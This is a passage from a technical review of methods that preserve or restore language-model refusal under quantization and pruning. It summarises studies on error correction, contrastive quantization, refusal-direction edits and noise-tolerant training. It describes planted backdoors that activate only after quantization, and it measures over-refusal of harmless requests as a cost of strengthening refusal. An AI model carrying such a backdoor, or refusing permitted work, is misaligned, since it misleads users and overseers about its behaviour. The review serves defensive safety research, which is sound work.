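No published study appears to have tried this correction with a refusal direction, although low-rank corrections are common in compression. *QuaSAR* (2026) lists several, including QERA and SVDQuant.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) used such a correction against planted backdoors that leave a model behaving normally at full precision but make it misbehave once a user quantizes it. Seo and colleagues ran the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and fed each matrix's inputs to its full-precision version as well. They found the directions in which the two versions' outputs differed most and corrected the error along the top 32, which added about 3.2% to the model's memory. With a single direction r, their formula reduces to the rank-one correction above.

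This study included matched controls, unlike the studies of safety-critical weights. The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared with each method of choosing 32 directions to correct.

| Planted behaviour | No repair | Top 32 | Random 32 | Weakest 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a brand name (Qwen2.5-3B) | 76.4% | 0% | 64.3% | 75.1% |
| Refusing harmless requests (Llama-3.2-3B) | 17.8% | 0% | 12.4% | 15.8% |
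| Answering harmful requests (Gemma-2-2B) | 88.9% | 0% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

The choice of directions mattered, and correcting only the top one was enough in all three cases. But Seo and colleagues chose directions by the size of the error, without using any information about refusal. Backdoored models also had larger errors than clean ones, concentrated in fewer directions, so they may be unusually easy to repair this way. The experiments do not show that a rank-one correction would recover refusals lost to ordinary rounding.

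### Why a perfect reading might not restore refusal

The correction restores the reading along the refusal direction, but this may not affect compliance. In Kaya's experiments, several builds of Qwen2.5-3B had lower readings along that direction without becoming noticeably more compliant.

The correction also fixes only the error that each matrix adds. Earlier layers will already have changed the input from x to x̂, so the corrected matrix gives the reading for Wx̂ instead of Wx. Removing the new error can even make the reading worse if that error was cancelling an inherited one, as may happen in Qwen's partly protected attention cache. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) similarly proves that, for a method that adjusts each layer to offset inherited error, full correction can do harm when the inherited and new errors would largely have cancelled.

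Rounding also affects the matrices that read from the residual stream, so later layers may respond less strongly to an intact signal. A second rank-one correction, (Er)rᵀ, would restore how such a matrix responds to r, with the same overhead as the first. It would not restore the response to other features, such as those that help a model recognize a disguised request.

Kaya's 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B would be a good test case because its compliance rose when the reply began with a supplied opening. An experimenter could correct one copy along the refusal direction and other copies along random directions. If the reading along the refusal direction returned to normal but compliance stayed high, the lost refusals would have to depend on something else that rounding changed.

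## Changing the rounding objective or strengthening the refusal signal

Some methods try to protect refusal without storing any weights more precisely. They change how the quantizer rounds, or they change the model so that rounding does less damage. In the margin formula, rounding changes a refusal's margin m by about g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …, where eᵢ is the error in weight i and gᵢ is the margin's sensitivity to that weight. A quantizer can look for a combination of errors that reduces the margin less. Strengthening the refusal signal makes m larger, and training a model to tolerate noise should make the gᵢ smaller.

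### Pushing the compressed model away from its base

Wee and colleagues treat compression as partly undoing chat training. They designed a quantizer that pulls the compressed model towards the chat model and pushes it away from the base model, the version before chat training. They first called the method Alignment-Aware Quantization and later renamed it Contrastive Alignment Quantization.

The method inserts a transformation T before rounding:

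Wx = (WT)(T⁻¹x)

At full precision, replacing W with WT and x with T⁻¹x leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix T. But rounding WT and T⁻¹x produces different errors from rounding W and x, so T can be chosen to control the errors. The transformations merge into the stored weights, so they take no extra space.

To choose T, Wee and colleagues minimize

L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_q) − α × KL(p_base ‖ p_q)

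Each p is one model's set of probabilities for the next token, with p_q coming from the compressed model. KL is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as the difference between them increases. The first term covers only the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probabilities, and the second covers only the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. The researchers set α to 0.75.

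With α at 1 and every token included, matching the chat model exactly does not minimize the loss, though their appendix argues that it does. If the chat model gives a token less probability than the base model does, the loss keeps falling as the compressed model's probability for that token approaches zero. A smaller α can still push the compressed model to refuse more often than the chat model. Suppose a reply can open only with a refusal or with compliance, and the base model refuses 50% of the time and the chat model 60%. With α at 0.75 and both terms covering both openings, the loss is lowest when the compressed model refuses (0.6 − 0.75 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 90% of the time.

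The method can only rearrange rounding errors, so it probably cannot move a model that far. But the loss could still encourage over-refusal, which Wee and colleagues did not measure. They did see the instability when they set α to 1 and included every token, which raised perplexity to 69,031. Their 500-token selection kept it at 8.43.

The main test was the multiple-choice SafetyBench, with weights and activations at 4 bits. OSTQuant, which the new method builds on, was the best of the existing quantizers on all four models.

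| Model | Chat model at 16 bits | OSTQuant | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

Only the Llama-3.1-8B result improved by more than a point. Without the push away from the base model, the same set-up scored 57.5, so the push seems to account for the gain. However, the score was sensitive to the settings. It was 58.1 with α at 0.5 and 59.0 with α at 1, and the chosen settings gave the highest reported score for the final version, so a typical gain may be closer to one or two points. Much of the Llama gain came from questions about privacy and property, where the score rose from 50.0 to 58.4, slightly above the chat model's 57.8.

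A model can choose the safe answer in a multiple-choice test and still comply with a harmful request. The only evidence about refusal is a chart for Qwen2-7B, in which fewer AdvBench attacks succeeded than with the other quantizers. The calibration text was 128 passages from Wikipedia, so the loss never measures refusal directly. Every test combined OSTQuant's transformations with GPTQ rounding. Wee and colleagues leave weight-only formats, the kind most people download, to future work.

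### Repairing a fine-tuned model while rounding it

Quantization can also be used to repair earlier damage. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, start with chat models whose refusals have been weakened by fine-tuning on data containing harmful examples. They found that this fine-tuning brings the activations on harmful and harmless requests closer together, and they use the quantizer to separate them again.

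They first train a linear classifier at each layer of the original chat model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Then they quantize the fine-tuned model, using a different loss for each kind of request:

harmless request: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

harmful request: λ × log(1 + e^(−s))

Here h is a layer's activations averaged over tokens, hats mark quantized values, λ sets the weight of the second loss, and s is the classifier's score, which is positive for requests it labels harmful. The first loss keeps the layer's output on harmless requests close to its original value. The second falls from 3.05 at a score of −3 to 0.69 at zero and 0.05 at 3, so minimizing it pushes the activations on harmful requests further into the region the classifier labels harmful. The quantizer learns how to rescale channels and where to cap large weights. In terms of the margin formula, training favors quantization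 errors that increase the margin on harmful requests.

The table shows how often models answered harmful requests after fine-tuning on data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Accuracy is the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The repaired models use 8-bit weights and activations.

| Model | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2% → 8.7% | 48.3% → 47.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% → 4.0% | 68.8% → 66.5% |
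| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% → 5.8% | 74.3% → 72.8% |

These repairs are large and reduce accuracy only slightly, but they undo damage from fine-tuning rather than from rounding, since 8-bit rounding usually does little harm to refusal. With 4-bit weights, the Llama model answered 13.6% of harmful requests. With activations at 4 bits too, it answered only 2.9%, but its accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to guessing. Tan and colleagues rightly attribute that safety score to a broken model. They tested only one quantizer, OmniQuant, and used a single trained classifier to judge the replies.

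Treating the two kinds of request separately should limit over-refusal, but this is untested. The layer classifiers were trained on ordinary instructions and plainly harmful requests, so they may also score a harmless request as harmful if it sounds dangerous.

Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, uses SafeLoRA to correct the fine-tuning update and leaves the quantizer unchanged. SafeLoRA projects the update onto a subspace derived from the difference between the chat model and its base. In a GPTQ build of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary and 100 harmful examples, it cut the attack success rate from 83.7% to 0.2%, matching its performance at full precision. Tan and colleagues tested SafeLoRA on the same chat model with other training data, and the average rate of harmful answers fell only from 37.3% to 30.5%. Le's results are preliminary, so it is unclear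 which outcome is more typical.

### Turning up the refusal signal

The refusal signal can also be strengthened directly in the weights. Chhabra and Khalili did this in their pruned models. They took the refusal direction r from the original model and edited the matrices that write to the residual stream in one layer:

W_new = W + α r rᵀW

This edit multiplies those matrices' contribution to the reading along r by 1 + α‖r‖², where α is 0.01 for the feed-forward part and 0.02 for the attention part. If r has length 1, the edit increases that contribution by only 1% or 2%. But the formula uses the original difference in means, and if that had length 10, an α of 0.01 would double the contribution.

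Chhabra and Khalili report relative falls in successful attacks. Applied to their starting figures, these imply the following results for Llama 2, each out of 100 requests:

| Pruned copy | Plain requests answered | Requests with adversarial suffix answered |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, harmful calibration text | 17 → 10 | 13 → 11 |
| Wanda, ordinary calibration text | 17 → 14 | 24 → 14 |
| Magnitude pruning | 60 → 48 | 35 → 30 |

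The edit helped, but it did not restore the magnitude-pruned copy, which had answered 16 plain requests before pruning. Some of the Llama 3 figures cannot be right as reported. One copy answered one of 100 plain requests before the edit, so that count could not have fallen by 18.4%.

Accuracy on five general tasks changed by at most two points. Chhabra and Khalili scored safety only by keyword matching, so part of the gain may be a change in wording. They did not apply the edit to quantized models, test harmless requests or try a random direction for comparison.

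A stronger version is Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), which Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, apply to every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W_new = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here s is the refusal direction, computed from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and scaled to length 1, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄·x) to the output's component along s. Since w̄·x is the average of the matrix's outputs over all channels, the amount added does not depend on how harmful the request appears.

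ROSI therefore differs from Chhabra and Khalili's edit. The table compares the two for a model with two channels, a refusal direction of (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.1.

| Matrix output | Original reading | Chhabra and Khalili's edit | ROSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 5.5 | 5.35 |
| (8, −7) | −0.8 | −0.88 | −0.75 |

Multiplying the reading makes a positive signal more positive and a negative one more negative. ROSI raises both readings because both outputs have a positive average.

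Abu Shairah and colleagues tested nine chat models on 550 harmful requests and 512 ordinary instructions. ROSI increased refusals of harmful requests in all nine, most of all in those that had refused least. These are five of them:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Harmful jailbreak prompts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |
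| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |

Llama Guard judged the plain requests and WildGuard judged the jailbreak prompts, so each result depends on one judge model. Scores on general benchmarks mostly changed by less than a point, but Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 4.4 points on a reading test.

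None of these models had been compressed. According to the margin formula, ROSI should make refusals harder for rounding to flip, but confirming this would require quantizing the edited models. The order of editing and compression also matters, because a developer who edits a model after compressing it must either round the edited matrices again or keep the edit as a separate rank-one term.

Experiments on "uncensored" models, fine-tuned not to refuse, suggest that the source of the direction also matters. When Abu Shairah and colleagues computed the direction with an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, ROSI increased refusals in all four models, for example from 50% to 86% in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model. Without the instruction, three of the four refused less than before the edit. If compression has badly damaged refusal, it would therefore be safer to compute the direction from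 the original model, as Chhabra and Khalili did.

### The cost in mistaken refusals

Strengthening the refusal signal by the same amount on every request reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. In the earlier example, the refusal threshold is 5, readings average 8 on harmful requests and 2 on harmless ones, and the standard deviation is 1.5.

| Change to the readings | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
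|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Add 1 to every reading | 0.4% | 9.1% |
| Multiply every reading by 1.2 | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| Add 1 to readings on harmful requests only | 0.4% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the readings widens the gap between the averages, but it also increases the variation within each group. On its own, it has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 5 to 4.17. It does help against noise added afterward, such as rounding error in later layers, because that noise does not grow with the signal.

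If rounding has weakened the refusal signal by the same amount on every prompt, adding a constant amount back is a good remedy. It would be a poor one for Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, which already refused more harmless jailbreak-style requests than the original model did.

Choosing a better refusal direction does not seem to avoid the trade-off, since Joad and colleagues found it with all eleven of their directions. Their test was demanding because the unmodified model already refused half of the harmless prompts by mistake. The harmless requests in the ROSI study were much easier because they were ordinary instructions that did not sound dangerous.

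ROSI raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points on harmful requests and 7.2 points on harmless ones. If one request in 100 is harmful, the edited model would refuse about nine more harmful requests and about 713 more harmless ones out of every 10,000 requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives about one more refusal of a harmful request and no measured increase in refusals of harmless ones.

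Some methods try to steer the model towards refusal only when a request is harmful. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a gate for Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention. A linear classifier checks each prompt once, and the gate amplifies the refusal direction only if the classifier detects harm. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) instead steers towards refusal if the activations already point along the refusal direction, and towards acceptance if they do not. *OPIUM* (2026) adjusts the steering vector so that it has the usual effect on harmful prompts but leaves activations on harmless ones nearly unchanged. The paper also tests this on harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals.

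A gate also has to keep working after compression. The recognition scores that Prosvirnin and colleagues measured are encouraging, because they hardly changed at 4 bits except in the smallest model. But a gate would not help when the model fails to recognize a disguised request as harmful.

### Training against weight noise

Liu and colleagues tried to make safety training itself tolerate errors in the weights. Ordinary training calculates the slope of the loss f at the current weights θ. Zeroth-order training estimates a slope by shifting all the weights in a random direction v, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the losses:

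slope estimate = v × [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β)

β sets the size of the shift. Over many random directions, this procedure minimizes the average loss in a neighbourhood of θ, not just the loss at θ. Suppose two solutions have losses 50x² and 0.5x², where x is the error in a weight. Both losses are zero without error, but errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 raise the average losses to 0.5 and 0.005, so the method favours the second, flatter solution.

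Because these estimates are noisy, the method is slow for large models. Liu and colleagues therefore gave Llama-3-8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training followed by only 10 zeroth-order steps, which they applied to the layers where noise and quantization had raised the safety loss most. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, according to the HarmBench classifier.

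| Disturbance | Original | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training. It lowered the starting rate and made the model less sensitive to rounding, so 4-bit weights added 2.3 points to the rate instead of 10.3. Wider margins would have this effect. The training lowered general accuracy by 1.2 points, and the zeroth-order steps lowered it almost no further.

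Those later steps brought smaller gains. Llama Guard improved more under 4-bit weights and activations, from 25.0% to 17.7%. In a control, 100 ordinary steps plus 10 zeroth-order steps gave lower average attack rates than 110 ordinary steps under every disturbance, so longer training alone does not explain the gains.

It is less clear whether the model's response became flatter. When Liu and colleagues applied the zeroth-order steps to all layers, harmful answers with 4-bit weights fell from 9.0% to 6.7%, or by about seven requests. Under the weight noise in the table, all three safety measures stayed the same. This training is supposed to protect against noise in the weights, so a flatter response should have helped there too.

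The small updates may instead have moved some weights across rounding boundaries, changing the pattern of rounding errors. Kaya's experiments show that such a change can shift compliance by several points. The layer comparison fits this explanation. When the steps were confined to layers chosen by each of three scores, the rate of harmful answers under weight noise was 10.7% for all three, but with 4-bit weights it ranged from 9.0% to 13.7%. Repeating the zeroth-order steps with new random directions, and rounding each result with several quantizers, would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

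The results for Qwen2-7B are weaker evidence of protection, because 4-bit weights had not made the original model less safe. Ordinary training reduced harmful answers at that precision from 27.7% to 8.7%, and the zeroth-order steps reduced them to 7.7%, a difference of three requests. With activations also at 4 bits, the original model's perplexity rose to 3,232. The HarmBench classifier found no harmful answers among its replies, but Llama Guard labelled 72% of them unsafe, and keyword matching counted all of them as successful attacks.

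Liu and colleagues did not report how often the model refused harmless requests, so the ordinary safety training may have widened the margin on harmful requests partly by making the model more likely to refuse in general. Measuring refusals of harmful and harmless requests before and after rounding would show how much the model had become better at telling them apart and how much it had become more likely to refuse both.
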